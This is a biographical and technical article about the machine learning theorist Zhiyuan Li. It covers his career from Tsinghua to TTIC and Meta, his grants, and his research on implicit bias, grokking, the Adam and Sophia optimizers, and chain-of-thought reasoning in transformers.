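# Zhiyuan Li: career and research in machine learning theory

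## From Tsinghua to Princeton, Stanford, TTIC and Meta

Zhiyuan Li (李志远) is a computer scientist who studies the theory of machine learning, the mathematics of why programs that learn from examples succeed or fail. He is a tenure-track assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), currently on leave at Meta Superintelligence Labs, an artificial intelligence division of the company that owns Facebook. Li announced the leave on his homepage on 2 October 2026, without giving a start date or describing the job. Most of his papers study how neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most of today's AI, train and why they do well on data outside their training set. More recently, he has also studied what language models gain by writing out their reasoning.

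### Education and posts

Li studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing from August 2013 to June 2017. He was in the Yao Class, a selective undergraduate programme in computer science named after its founder, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. In his CV, Li describes it as the "Special CS Pilot Class".

By the time he graduated, he had co-written three papers, none about neural networks. Two appeared in 2016 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. *Learning in Games*, with Dylan Foster, Thodoris Lykouris, Karthik Sridharan and Éva Tardos, studies how fast the joint behaviour of players becomes good when they keep adjusting their strategies by a learning rule. The other, with Yexiang Xue, Stefano Ermon, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman, is about a hard problem in probabilistic inference, which is to find the most likely values of some unknowns while summing over all possible values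 of the rest. The third paper, on the stability of two-sided markets, was nominated for best paper at AAMAS 2017, a conference on systems of interacting agents. The games paper is perhaps the closest to his later work, since it also concerns where a simple step-by-step learning rule ends up.

In September 2017 Li began a PhD at Princeton University under Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist who was turning to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Li's first Princeton paper, from 2018, was in an older branch of learning theory, which studies algorithms that must make decisions one after another as data arrive. That autumn he was a teaching assistant for a course on theoretical machine learning and gave a guest lecture in another on the foundations of deep learning. By 2019 he had switched to deep learning, and all six papers that his CV dates to that year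 are about neural networks.

He received a master's degree in 2019, according to TTIC, and his doctorate in 2022. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates and advisers, lists the same year, adviser and thesis title as Li's CV. The title, "Bridging Theory and Practice in Deep Learning: Optimization and Generalization", fits the papers he had been publishing, which covered both idealized, infinitely wide networks and techniques that practitioners use every day, such as normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, and schedules for changing the size of the training steps.

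From September 2022 to August 2023, Li was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University with Tengyu Ma. An old member list of a Princeton University research group includes Li as a graduate student and Ma as an alumnus with a 2017 PhD.

Li joined TTIC in September 2023. According to its *About Us and Mission Statement*, TTIC is an independent computer science institute that opened in September 2003. Its founder was the Toyota Technological Institute in Nagoya, a small private engineering school endowed by the Toyota Motor Corporation. Earnings from an endowment of about $255 million fund TTIC, including every faculty position. It has PhD students but no undergraduates, and its professors teach one class a year. Li taught convex optimization in 2024 and 2026, and statistical and computational learning theory in 2025.

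The institute is on the University of Chicago campus, and students at each can register for courses at the other. Li is affiliated faculty in the university's computer science department. He was also visiting faculty at Google Research until April 2026, some months before he announced his move to Meta.

### Collaborators and students

Li's 2025 CV lists 50 papers besides the thesis. Arora co-authored 16 of them, followed by Kaifeng Lyu with nine, Wei Hu with eight, Simon Du with seven, and Dingli Yu and Tianhao Wang with five each. Hu's and Du's papers with Li are mostly from the early Princeton work on very wide networks. Hu and Yu were graduate students in the same Princeton group as Li. Author order doesn't reliably show who did what, because eleven of the 50 papers list authors alphabetically, as is customary in theoretical computer science.

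Li's papers with Ma begin around his Stanford year and continue after it. Hong Liu co-authored three of them, all on language models. Kaiyue Wen co-authored another three, two of them on the sharpness of the solutions that training finds, meaning how steeply the error rises when the parameters change slightly. Wen was an undergraduate at Tsinghua before going to Stanford for graduate study, and *Group*, Li's list of his students and visitors, includes Wen as a past intern.

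Li's senior collaborator at TTIC is Nathan Srebro. Their first joint paper appeared in 2019, before Li's appointment there, and its first author, Behnam Neyshabur, had been a postdoc in the Princeton group. Srebro had long worked on the question Li studies. When TTIC (2026) reported Srebro's election to an endowed chair, it listed among his contributions the idea that a training method's bias toward certain solutions is a central driving force in deep learning.

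Li's PhD students at TTIC are Shuo Xie, Mohamad Amin Mohamadi and Chenxiao Yang, and the institute's student directory lists him as the sole adviser of all three. His own list adds Beining Wu, a PhD student in statistics at the University of Chicago. Xie works with him on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters. Mohamadi is the first author of a paper with him on why networks sometimes generalize late. According to his CV, Yang started in September 2024, after an internship at Amazon Web Services hosted by David Wipf. Yang and Li have since written two papers with Wipf on the reasoning and generation abilities of language models. Two other co-authors in this area, Nirmit Joshi and Marko Medvedev, are Srebro's students.

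Li's connection with Google also goes back to the Princeton years. In 2022 Li published a paper with Sanjiv Kumar, Sashank Reddi and two of their colleagues on making network training more robust. Kumar and Reddi were Li's co-authors again in 2025, on work with Xie about optimizers and on work about models that run the same layers repeatedly.

### Grants and honours

Princeton gave Li a merit fellowship when he arrived, and Microsoft Research gave him a PhD Fellowship from 2020 to 2022. Conferences have selected several of his papers for talks, which most accepted papers do not get. These include an oral presentation at ICLR 2021 for a paper on why convolutional networks, long standard for images, need fewer training examples than plain networks, a long presentation at ICML 2022, and another oral at NeurIPS 2023. He has been an area chair, who oversees the review of submissions, for NeurIPS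 every year from 2023 to 2026 and for ICML in 2025.

OpenAI has funded work by Li and Arora on supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. In March 2026 TTIC announced a larger grant of $3 million from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, to Li and two colleagues from his time at Princeton, Arora and Wei Hu, who is now a professor at the University of Michigan. They will study why large language models can do tasks that nobody explicitly showed them in training. Li compared this to someone fluent in French and expert in tax law who can write a French tax brief without having studied French tax law. He wants to find out when such a combination works cleanly and when it produces errors that neither a linguist nor a tax lawyer would make alone, which he told TTIC no one really knows yet.

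On 13 May 2026 Li reported a $600,000 CAREER award for early-career faculty from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The project aims to develop a theory of optimization that accounts for a network's architecture. Engineers still choose many training methods by trial and error, and Li proposes to work out which method suits which kind of layer. He also plans to study how the choice of method affects the trained model beyond its training error, such as its performance on data unlike the training data.

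A public grants database that reproduces NSF's *CAREER* record for Li, award 2544658, lists a smaller sum, $349,963, and an end date of 31 May 2031. The most likely explanation is that $600,000 is the planned total and $349,963 is the amount NSF has committed so far. NSF's *Chapter VI*, part of its guide to awards, describes "continuing grants", which NSF pays out in portions as it approves each annual report. NSF's *CAREER* grant to Rana Hanocka of the University of Chicago, from the same year, has an estimated total of $600,000 and $360,549 committed, and the database lists the lower number as the NSF award amount. This explanation holds only if Li's grant is of the same type, which seems probable but is not certain.

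### The question behind the work

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means adjusting them until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. The goal is generalization, which means doing well on data the model was not trained on.

Statisticians long advised keeping the number of parameters well below the number of examples, so that a model could fit the data only by capturing a real pattern. Modern neural networks are often overparameterized, with more parameters than training examples. Many different parameter settings then fit the data perfectly, though a good share of them may be useless on new data. Yet the trained networks often generalize well, so something other than the fit to the data must determine which solution training finds.

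Suppose a café receipt shows that two coffees and one bun cost 5 dollars, and the task is to learn the price of a coffee, *w*₁, and the price of a bun, *w*₂. The model predicts a bill of 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ for this customer, so there are two parameters and one data point. Prices of 2 dollars for a coffee and 1 for a bun fit exactly, but so do 2.50 and 0, 1 and 3, and every other pair on the line 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 5. These three pairs predict different bills for a customer who buys one coffee and three buns: 5 dollars for the first pair, 2.50 for the second and 10 for the third.

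The usual way to train is gradient descent, which changes the parameters by repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Take as the error half the squared gap between the predicted and the true bill:

*E* = ½(2*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 5)²

The gap *r* is 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 5. The slope of the error is 2*r* in the direction of *w*₁ and *r* in the direction of *w*₂. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a fixed fraction of each slope, here a tenth, from the corresponding price. When both prices start at zero, the gap is −5 and the first step leads to (1, 0.5). The gap is then −2.5, and the next two steps lead to (1.5, 0.75) and (1.75, 0.875). The gap halves with each step, and the prices approach (2, 1).

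Starting from zero, the prices could only end at (2, 1). The receipt has two coffees and one bun on it, so each step changes the price of coffee by twice as much as the price of a bun. The two prices therefore stay in the ratio 2 to 1, and only one pair on the line of solutions has that ratio. That pair is also the solution closest to the starting point. The squares of its two prices add up to 5, against 6.25 for the pair (2.5, 0) and 10 for (1, 3). The formula for *E* has no term that favors small prices, so this result comes from the training method. Theorists call a method's tendency to end at one kind of solution, among the many that fit the data, its implicit bias.

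The bias depends on seemingly harmless details, such as where training starts and how the formula is written. If training starts from (0, 3) instead of zero, it ends at (0.8, 3.4), again the solution nearest to the start. A change in how the formula is written can matter even more. Suppose the model stores two numbers *u*₁ and *u*₂, computes the prices as their squares, and trains in extremely small steps with both numbers starting at 0.01. (In the limit of infinitely small steps, the procedure is called gradient flow.) Each price now grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and coffee has twice the growth rate of the bun, so the two prices drift very far apart from their tiny start. By the time the bill comes to 5 dollars, coffee has reached about 2.49 and the bun is still below 2 cents. With the same data and the same error, training now puts nearly all of the cost on one item instead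 of spreading it over both.

Whether either bias helps depends on the café's true prices. If coffee costs 2 dollars and a bun 1, the first version of the model will get every later receipt right. If the bun is free with the coffee, the second will come very close. If the true prices are 1 and 3, both versions fit the one receipt they have but will be badly wrong about the next customer's. Explaining generalization therefore requires showing both which solution training finds and why that solution suits the data.

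The first part takes a few lines of algebra for the receipt. But in a deep network, the output is a complicated function of the parameters, the direction of steepest descent changes during training, and no fixed ratio determines the end point in advance. The step size, the random choice of examples at each step and the layout of layers can all affect where training ends.

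## How training selects a solution, and why networks grok

### The kernel regime

For networks with extremely wide layers, theorists can write down where training will end. The wider a network is, the less each parameter has to move, relative to its size, for the network to fit its training data. If the parameters barely move, the output is nearly a straight-line function of them:

*f*(θ, *x*) ≈ *f*(θ₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(θ₀, *x*) · (θ − θ₀)

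Here *x* is an input, θ is the list of parameters and θ₀ is that list at the start of training. The gradient ∇*f*(θ₀, *x*) measures how strongly the output responds to each parameter. Its entries are fixed features of the input, just as "two coffees, one bun" described the café receipt. Training only finds the weight to give each feature and, as with the receipt, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. Theorists call this the kernel regime. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are by multiplying their features one by one and adding up the products.

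Arthur Jacot and colleagues described this limit in 2018 for plain networks. For convolutional networks, researchers believed the exact kernel was infeasible to compute on large datasets. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora, Du, Li and three coauthors found an efficient algorithm for it. They also proved that a sufficiently wide finite network makes nearly the same predictions as the kernel.

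The kernel of an 11-layer convolutional network correctly classified 77% of test images on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. This was 10 percentage points better than the best earlier fixed kernel, and 5 or 6 points worse than the same kind of network at ordinary width. The comparison left out standard techniques such as batch normalization, so networks used in practice probably had a larger lead. Fixed features can therefore account for much, but not all, of a network's performance on images.

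### Noise and flat solutions

With fixed features and exact gradients, training stops when the error reaches zero. But practitioners usually compute each step from a few randomly chosen examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021), Li, Wang and Arora showed that noise in the steps can keep moving the parameters long after the model fits its data.

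Their main example uses label noise, which means shifting the correct answer up or down at random before every step. In an overparameterized model, the perfect fits form a connected surface, like the line of price pairs that match the receipt. The noise knocks the parameters off this surface and the slope of the error brings them back, but nothing reverses movement along the surface. The knocks average out to zero, but the corrections do not quite cancel, because the error rises more steeply in some places than in others. As a result, the parameters drift slowly toward flatter places, where a small change in them raises the error less.

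The speed of the drift is proportional to the square of the step size η, so the parameters need about 1/η² steps to move a significant distance. With η = 0.001, that is a million steps. An earlier analysis by Guy Blanc and colleagues covered only about 1/η^1.6 steps, or 63,000 in this case, during which the parameters hardly move.

Li and colleagues showed that the drift can improve generalization. Suppose a model has to predict a number from *d* inputs, of which only κ matter. In the kernel regime, gradient descent needs a number of examples proportional to *d*. With a tenth as many examples as inputs, the error there is at least 90% of what always guessing zero would give, however long training lasts. With label noise, about κ log *d* examples are enough, from almost any starting point. The proof is for a simple model that stores each coefficient as a difference of two squares, and it requires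 very small steps.

Training's tendency to find flat solutions may not fully explain why networks generalize. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this explanation on a small puzzle in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. For a two-layer network without bias terms (constants that shift the level at which a neuron switches on), they proved that all the flattest perfect fits generalize, given slightly more than *d* examples.

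This no longer holds when the network has bias terms. Each neuron can then switch on for exactly one training example and no other input. Such a network is a lookup table with no answer for unseen inputs, yet it is as flat as a network that fits the training data perfectly can be. With *d* = 30 and 100 training examples, it would fail on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs. In experiments with this architecture, an algorithm that seeks flat solutions also failed to generalize.

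In a network with a simplified normalization layer, such an algorithm found a solution that generalizes, even though flat solutions that only memorize the training data also exist. Wen and colleagues had expected these algorithms to fail wherever such memorizing solutions exist. Something other than flatness must have led the algorithm to the solution that generalizes, but they could not identify what it was.

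### Grokking

If a model's parameters keep moving after it fits its training data perfectly, it could start to generalize much later. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in small networks learning arithmetic, and called it grokking. The networks reached perfect accuracy on the training data while doing little better than chance on new data. Long afterward, they began to generalize rather suddenly.

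Li's best-known work on the subject, with Kaifeng Lyu, Jin and three others, is *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin et al., 2023). The paper begins by reproducing grokking in a simple setting, addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. The network trained on 40% of the 9,409 pairs of numbers. It had two layers and a width of 1,024, and it learned by plain gradient descent with weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters toward zero. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance. Test accuracy then jumped to 100% after about ten times as many steps. Larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the jump.

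Their explanation is that training has one implicit bias early on and a different one later. The theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by a number *c* multiplies the output by a fixed power of *c*, written *c*ᴸ. Training starts from weights scaled up by a large factor α, with a small weight decay λ. For a long time, the parameters are close to

θ(*t*) ≈ α*e*^(−λ*t*) θ̄

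where θ̄ is the starting point before scaling. The weights shrink, but their proportions stay almost the same. The output is (α*e*^(−λ*t*))ᴸ times what it would be without the scaling. While this multiplier is large, a tiny change in the proportions changes the output enough to fit all the training data. The features therefore stay nearly fixed, and the network is a kernel predictor even though its weights may have shrunk many times over.

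This lasts until α*e*^(−λ*t*) falls to about 1, at time (1/λ) log α. The network can then keep its fit only by changing the proportions of its weights, which changes its features. From there, weight decay drives it toward the smallest weights that still fit the data. In classification, this amounts to a large margin, meaning that for weights of a given overall size, the correct answer leads by as much as possible on the training example where its lead is smallest.

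With α = 100 and λ = 0.0001, the switch comes at about 46,000 units of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Halving λ doubles this to 92,000. Doubling α adds only about 7,000, because α enters through its logarithm. In the modulo 97 experiment, test accuracy jumped after roughly ten million steps of size 0.002, or 20,000 units. The weight decay there was also 0.0001, so 1/λ is 10,000 units and the delay is of the size the theory suggests.

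The café receipt shows the switch in miniature. Let the model store each price as a difference of two squares, *u*² − *v*², and start all four numbers at 100. The price predictions are then zero at first, and the model fits the receipt in far less than one unit of time. In this model, weight decay has almost exactly the effect of gradually lowering the starting scale. At time *t*, the prices are those that training without weight decay would have reached from a start at 100*e*^(−λ*t*). With λ = 0.0001, they change as follows:

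| Time | Effective starting scale | Coffee | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 23,000 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 46,000 | 1 | 2.04 | 0.92 |
| 69,000 | 0.1 | 2.42 | 0.16 |
| 92,000 | 0.01 | 2.49 | 0.02 |

All five rows fit the receipt. If the bun is really free, the model is wrong about other receipts for a long time and then becomes nearly right, which is grokking. If a coffee really costs 2 dollars and a bun 1 dollar, the model reaches the right prices almost at once but later moves away from them, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking.

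They produced both in experiments. In the first, a model of this type trained on 256 examples, each with 100,000 inputs, only three of which mattered. It fitted the training data quickly but reached 100% test accuracy much later. They then built a dataset that suited the early bias and trained a model on 32 examples from it. This model first reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but after much longer training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level. Stopping training early would have kept the good solution.

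Another experiment used a 97-by-97 multiplication table with 95% of its entries missing. In the kernel regime, the model fills every missing entry with zero. Training took about 10 steps to fit the visible entries and about a million to recover the missing ones.

The theorem describes the limit in which α grows toward infinity and λ shrinks accordingly. In that limit, the network is still a kernel predictor at any fixed fraction of the time (1/λ) log α below 100%, such as 99%, and by 101% it has reached a candidate for the large-margin solution. The table shows a much more gradual change at α = 100. The theorem also assumes gradient flow and smooth networks, so it doesn't cover the network in the modulo 97 experiment, whose activation function has a kink. It guarantees only that the late solution meets a first-order condition for being optimal, which inferior solutions can also meet.

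Weight decay mainly affects how suddenly the network generalizes. Without it, the modulo 97 network still generalized eventually, but its test accuracy rose gradually between times 10^100 and 10^10,000. The researchers could only reach such times by increasing the step size as the error shrank. Label noise can also cause grokking, through the drift that Li had studied with Wang and Arora.

### Why modular addition needs learned features

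The two-phase account does not explain why the early solution is so bad at modular addition in particular. Many architectures fail at it in the same way, which suggests the cause lies in the task. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues traced the failure to a symmetry in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024).

A network usually has a separate input for each number; the number 5 turns on one input and leaves the others off. The random starting weights contain no information that 5 comes after 4, so relabeling all the numbers would not change how well training works on average. A method that learns true addition must therefore learn every relabeled version of the addition table equally well.

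With *n* training examples, a kernel method's prediction is always a weighted sum of *n* functions, one for each example. The kernel that defines these functions is fixed before the method sees any data. So few functions cannot closely approximate most of the scrambled tables, and by symmetry the method does no better on the real one. An ordinary network faces the same symmetry, but it can escape this limit because its features adapt to the answers.

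For addition modulo *p*, Mohamadi and colleagues proved that such a kernel method needs a constant fraction of all possible data points. With less, its squared error is at least half that of always answering zero. Networks whose largest weight is small need far less data. (The authors chose this measure because AdamW, a widely used optimizer, tends to keep it small.)

| Version of the task | Possible data points | Share a symmetric kernel method needs | Share a network with small maximum weights needs |
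|---|---|---|---|
| Regression: does *a* + *b* equal *c*? | *p*³ | constant | about 1/*p* |
| Classification: which *c* equals *a* + *b*? | *p*² | constant | about *p*^(−1/3) |

The last column leaves out logarithms and constant factors. For *p* = 97, the shares would be about 1% and 22%. In their classification experiments, the authors used twice the basic amount, which would be 44% of the pairs for *p* = 97. So the two kinds of method do not differ dramatically at this size, and the 40% in the earlier experiment is also a sizeable fraction. The theorem matters mainly because the share that a network needs keeps shrinking as *p* grows, while the share that a kernel needs does not.

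The lower bound applies only to squared error, and a classifier can have a large squared error and still pick the right answer every time. The authors expect a similar bound for accuracy but have not proved it. They also have not proved that gradient descent finds networks with small maximum weights, though it did in their experiments, where they added a slight penalty on the largest weight.

Their measurements fit the two-phase account well. In two-layer networks and in a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed a great deal. Smaller starting weights, which push a network out of the kernel regime sooner, removed the gap between training and test accuracy but slowed training overall. The paper also remarks that delayed generalization had perhaps appeared in the 2021 work on label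 noise, before it was known as grokking. Li is an author of both papers.

### Rival explanations and newer tests

Ziming Liu and colleagues had proposed that networks generalize only when the overall size of their weights falls within a "Goldilocks zone," which networks with large starting weights take a long time to reach. Lyu and colleagues object that size alone cannot matter in a homogeneous network, since halving every weight leaves all its classifications unchanged. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) likewise describes the link between weight size and grokking as a well-known correlation whose cause is unclear. Vimal Thilak and colleagues pointed instead to recurring swings in the size of the last layer's weights under adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each parameter. These swings may contribute in some cases, but the modulo 97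 network grokked under plain gradient descent.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues suggested that a network holds both a memorizing solution and a generalizing one, and that the generalizing one needs smaller weights but takes longer to learn. This is close to the late phase in Lyu's account, where weight decay favors small weights. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed trained networks and found that they add numbers using trigonometric functions. This finding describes the solution networks reach, not why they take so long to reach it, so it is compatible with either view.

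Models that grok without learning any features pose a more serious challenge. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) gives a complete proof of grokking in ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay. In the receipt example, the plain linear model starts at (0, 3) and quickly reaches (0.8, 3.4), which fits the receipt. Fitting the receipt cannot correct the remaining error, but weight decay slowly removes it, and the prices drift to (2, 1). A change from fixed to learned features is therefore not the only possible cause of grokking. In modular addition, however, Mohamadi's lower bound makes a purely linear explanation unlikely for large *p*.

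The same paper says that nobody has rigorously proved that grokking results from the change from fixed to learned features. This is fair for Lyu's general theorem, which does not guarantee that the late solution is the best one. It seems too strict for the incomplete tables, where Lyu and colleagues proved both that the early solution fails and that training eventually recovers the missing entries, though not how soon.

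Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, have since explained in more detail how features could start to change. Weight decay always leaves a little error, even when every training answer is correct. For each component of the target, the fraction left over is *D*λ/(Λ + *D*λ), where Λ is how strongly the current features represent that component and *D* is the power that governs the network's scaling. The leftover error is thus largest, relative to the target, where the features are weakest, and it drives the features to grow there. Pracher and colleagues predicted a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) steps and found this pattern in grids of 7,560 small networks and 1,890 transformers.

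This supports the account, but the derivation follows only one component of the target and assumes that leftover error strengthens the matching features. Pracher and colleagues also note that linear models have the same 1/(ηλ) delay, so the timing cannot show that features are being learned. Both they and Mohamadi's group saw the kernel change after the networks had fitted their training data, which is better evidence of feature learning.

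Other recent work questions when this change starts, or whether there is a kernel phase at all. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, studied a model closely related to modular addition and found that the model has a kernel limit only if its groups of parameters are independent of one another. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses different mathematics to compare the solutions but keeps the division into an early kernel phase and a late feature-learning phase. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), which studies training with AdamW, assumes that useful features already exist when the network has memorized its data. The paper describes this assumption as compatible with the two-phase account, but if it holds, time spent in the kernel regime cannot explain the delay after memorization in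 those networks.

The most direct objection comes from Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They tracked a network's final layer separately from the layers below it, which turn the input into features. In modular addition and two other standard tasks, the features improved gradually from early in training, well before test accuracy rose. The final layer adapted faster and fit the training examples before the features were good enough to generalize. On this view there is no frozen phase, because the features are improving slowly while the final layer's faster learning hides their progress.

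Chou and colleagues also re-examined a well-known case of grokking that Liu's group had produced on images of handwritten digits. They concluded that it was an artefact of the unusual training set-up, which first damages the features, so the later recovery looks like delayed generalization. This matters for Li's work because Lyu and colleagues took their combination of large starting weights and small weight decay from Liu's experiments. Their theorem still holds, but it may describe networks with ordinary starting weights less well. The gradual improvement is easier to reconcile with the theorem, which guarantees a sharp switch only in the limit of very large α.

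## Optimizers and written reasoning in language models

Most of Li's work on implicit bias concerns gradient descent, with or without noise, but engineers usually train language models with other optimizers. From his year at Stanford on, Li studied those optimizers and, separately, what a language model gains by writing out its reasoning.

### Adam, Sophia and the search for speed

Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its slope, so parameters with small slopes barely move. Adam, the usual choice for language models, corrects for this. For each parameter *w*, it keeps a running average *m* of the slope and a running average *v* of the squared slope. AdamW, a variant that adds weight decay λ, makes this change at each step:

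*w* ← *w* − η*m*/(√*v* + ε) − ηλ*w*

η is the step size and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two parameters have steady slopes of 100 and 0.01 and η is 0.001, gradient descent moves them by 0.1 and 0.00001. Ignoring weight decay, Adam moves both by 0.001 because it divides each slope by its typical size. If a slope keeps changing sign, *m* stays near zero and the parameter moves less.

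Equal moves have a drawback too, because they lower the error less in flat directions than in steep ones. In *Sophia*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) instead proposed dividing the slope by the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. If the error is 50*x*² + ½*y*² and both parameters are at 1, the slopes are 100 and 1, and so are the curvatures. Dividing slope by curvature gives 1 for both parameters, which is exactly their distance from the minimum.

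This is Newton's method, which is centuries old. It can head for the wrong point where the error surface curves downward, and measuring curvature is expensive. Sophia therefore estimates a single curvature value *h* per parameter, only every tenth step, and caps the result:

*w* ← *w* − η clip(*m*/max(γ*h*, ε), 1)

The clip function limits values to between −1 and 1, and γ controls how often clipping occurs. When the curvature estimate is negative, the function clips the update and the parameter moves by η, much as in Adam. Estimating the curvature adds about 5% to the average compute per step.

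Liu and colleagues tested Sophia on language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They reported that it reached the same loss as Adam with half the steps, computation and time. Sophia's advantage also seemed to grow with model size. After 100,000 steps, a 540-million-parameter model trained with Sophia matched a 770-million-parameter model trained with AdamW.

Later comparisons have been much less favorable. *No Train No Gain* (2023) reports numerical failures and diverging runs when Sophia was first added to existing training set-ups for two older language models, BERT and T5. In the most careful test, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers separately and found no significant speed-up from Sophia for models under 0.5 billion parameters.

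They also found a likely reason. The Sophia team had tuned AdamW's step size, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data. With full shuffling, AdamW works best with much larger steps, so the original comparison put it at a disadvantage. Three of the benchmark's four authors had co-written Sophia, which makes the correction more convincing. The benchmark did not retest Sophia at the larger sizes where its lead had looked greatest. But no optimizer in the benchmark beat AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best ones' advantage shrank to about 1.1.

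### Where AdamW ends up

In later papers on optimizers, Li returns to the question of which solution training selects. When AdamW converges, its step and its weight decay cancel, so *m*/√*v* equals −λ*w*. The magnitude of *m*/√*v* is at most about 1, so no parameter can end up larger than about 1/λ, or 10 with the common setting λ = 0.1. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024), Xie and Li describe the method as minimizing the loss under a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest parameter. Gradient descent with weight decay instead penalizes the sum of the squared parameters.

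Adam finds different prices for the café receipt, even without weight decay. The slope for coffee is always twice the slope for the bun, but Adam divides each slope by its own size, so both prices rise equally from zero. They end at 1.67 dollars each, which is the perfect fit with the smallest possible maximum price. Gradient descent from the same start reached 2 dollars for coffee and 1 dollar for the bun. AdamW with λ = 1 would hold each price to about 1 dollar, so the model could predict a bill of at most 3 dollars.

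*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2025), by Xie, Mohamadi and Li, uses the same norm to study the path of training. The steepest way down the loss landscape depends on how one measures the length of a step. If the straight-line length is limited, the best short step follows the gradient. If only the largest change in any single parameter is limited, the best step changes every parameter by the maximum amount allowed, which is roughly what Adam does.

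Adam's behavior depends on which quantities count as the individual parameters. Rotating the axes, so that each new parameter is a mixture of old ones, leaves the path of gradient descent unchanged but alters Adam's. Explaining Adam's success therefore requires examining the loss along the axes that a network uses.

*A Tale of Two Geometries* (2026), which Li wrote with Xie, Tianhao Wang and Beining Wu, widens the comparison to the families of adaptive optimizers, such as Adam, and non-Euclidean descent methods, which take the steepest step under a chosen measure of length other than straight-line distance. If Adam keeps no memory of earlier gradients, *m*/√*v* is the sign of the current gradient, and Adam becomes a non-Euclidean descent method.

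Li has also worked with Xie and others on structured preconditioners, which can rescale groups of parameters together. This work has practical relevance because all the fastest optimizers in the 2025 benchmark multiply gradients by matrices instead of rescaling each parameter separately.

### Why written steps add power

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens in parallel, but the layers run one after another. A model with 12 layers can therefore do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces the next token, however long the question is. If that token is an intermediate result, the model can use it as input for another pass through all 12 layers.

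Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made this argument precise. A good example is a sequence of shuffles of five cards, starting in the order ABCDE:

| Shuffle | Order the model writes down |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cards | BACDE |
| Move the last card to the front | EBACD |
| Swap the first two cards | BEACD |

Each line depends only on the line before it and one shuffle. A model that must answer at once could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Eight shuffles would take three rounds and 1,000 would take ten, so a network with a fixed number of layers should eventually run out of layers as the number of shuffles grows. Addition modulo 7 is easier to do in parallel because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so counting how often each one appears is enough.

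Li and colleagues measured this power with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that compute with ones and zeros. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates in it, and its size is the total number of gates. They matched three classes of problems to three kinds of fixed-depth transformer:

| Class | Circuits that solve the problems | Matching transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Fixed depth; AND, OR and NOT gates | Constant precision, no written steps |
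| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote | Logarithmic precision, no written steps |
| P/poly | Any depth | Constant precision, polynomially many written steps |

In all three classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length. Precision, the number of bits the transformer uses for each number, either stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the input length. Li and colleagues round after every addition, as real computers do, whereas earlier analyses rounded only at the end of a sum. The TC⁰ result also assumes fixed-point numbers, and they left open whether it holds for floating-point numbers with logarithmic precision.

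A transformer with constant precision and no written steps cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. With *T* written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can. In the proof, the model writes the value of one gate at each step. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer look up earlier tokens, fetches the gate's two inputs, and the rest of the layer computes the gate's output.

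A chain of thought with a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds nothing beyond the parallel classes, because a parallel circuit can try every possible chain at once. Ten binary tokens, for example, have only 1,024 possible values. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had reached a similar conclusion in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which found that logarithmic chains add little and that chains as long as the input add more.

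The claim that a transformer cannot solve the shuffle problem without written steps depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input gets longer. The theorem also allows a different transformer for each input length, so it does not guarantee that one set of weights works for all lengths.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks, including five-element shuffles. Without written steps, accuracy on the shuffles was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. With written steps, even shallow models solved the task. To check whether extra information alone explained the benefit, they trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. These models did worse on all three tasks that are hard to do in parallel, but did well on addition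 modulo 7 at moderate lengths.

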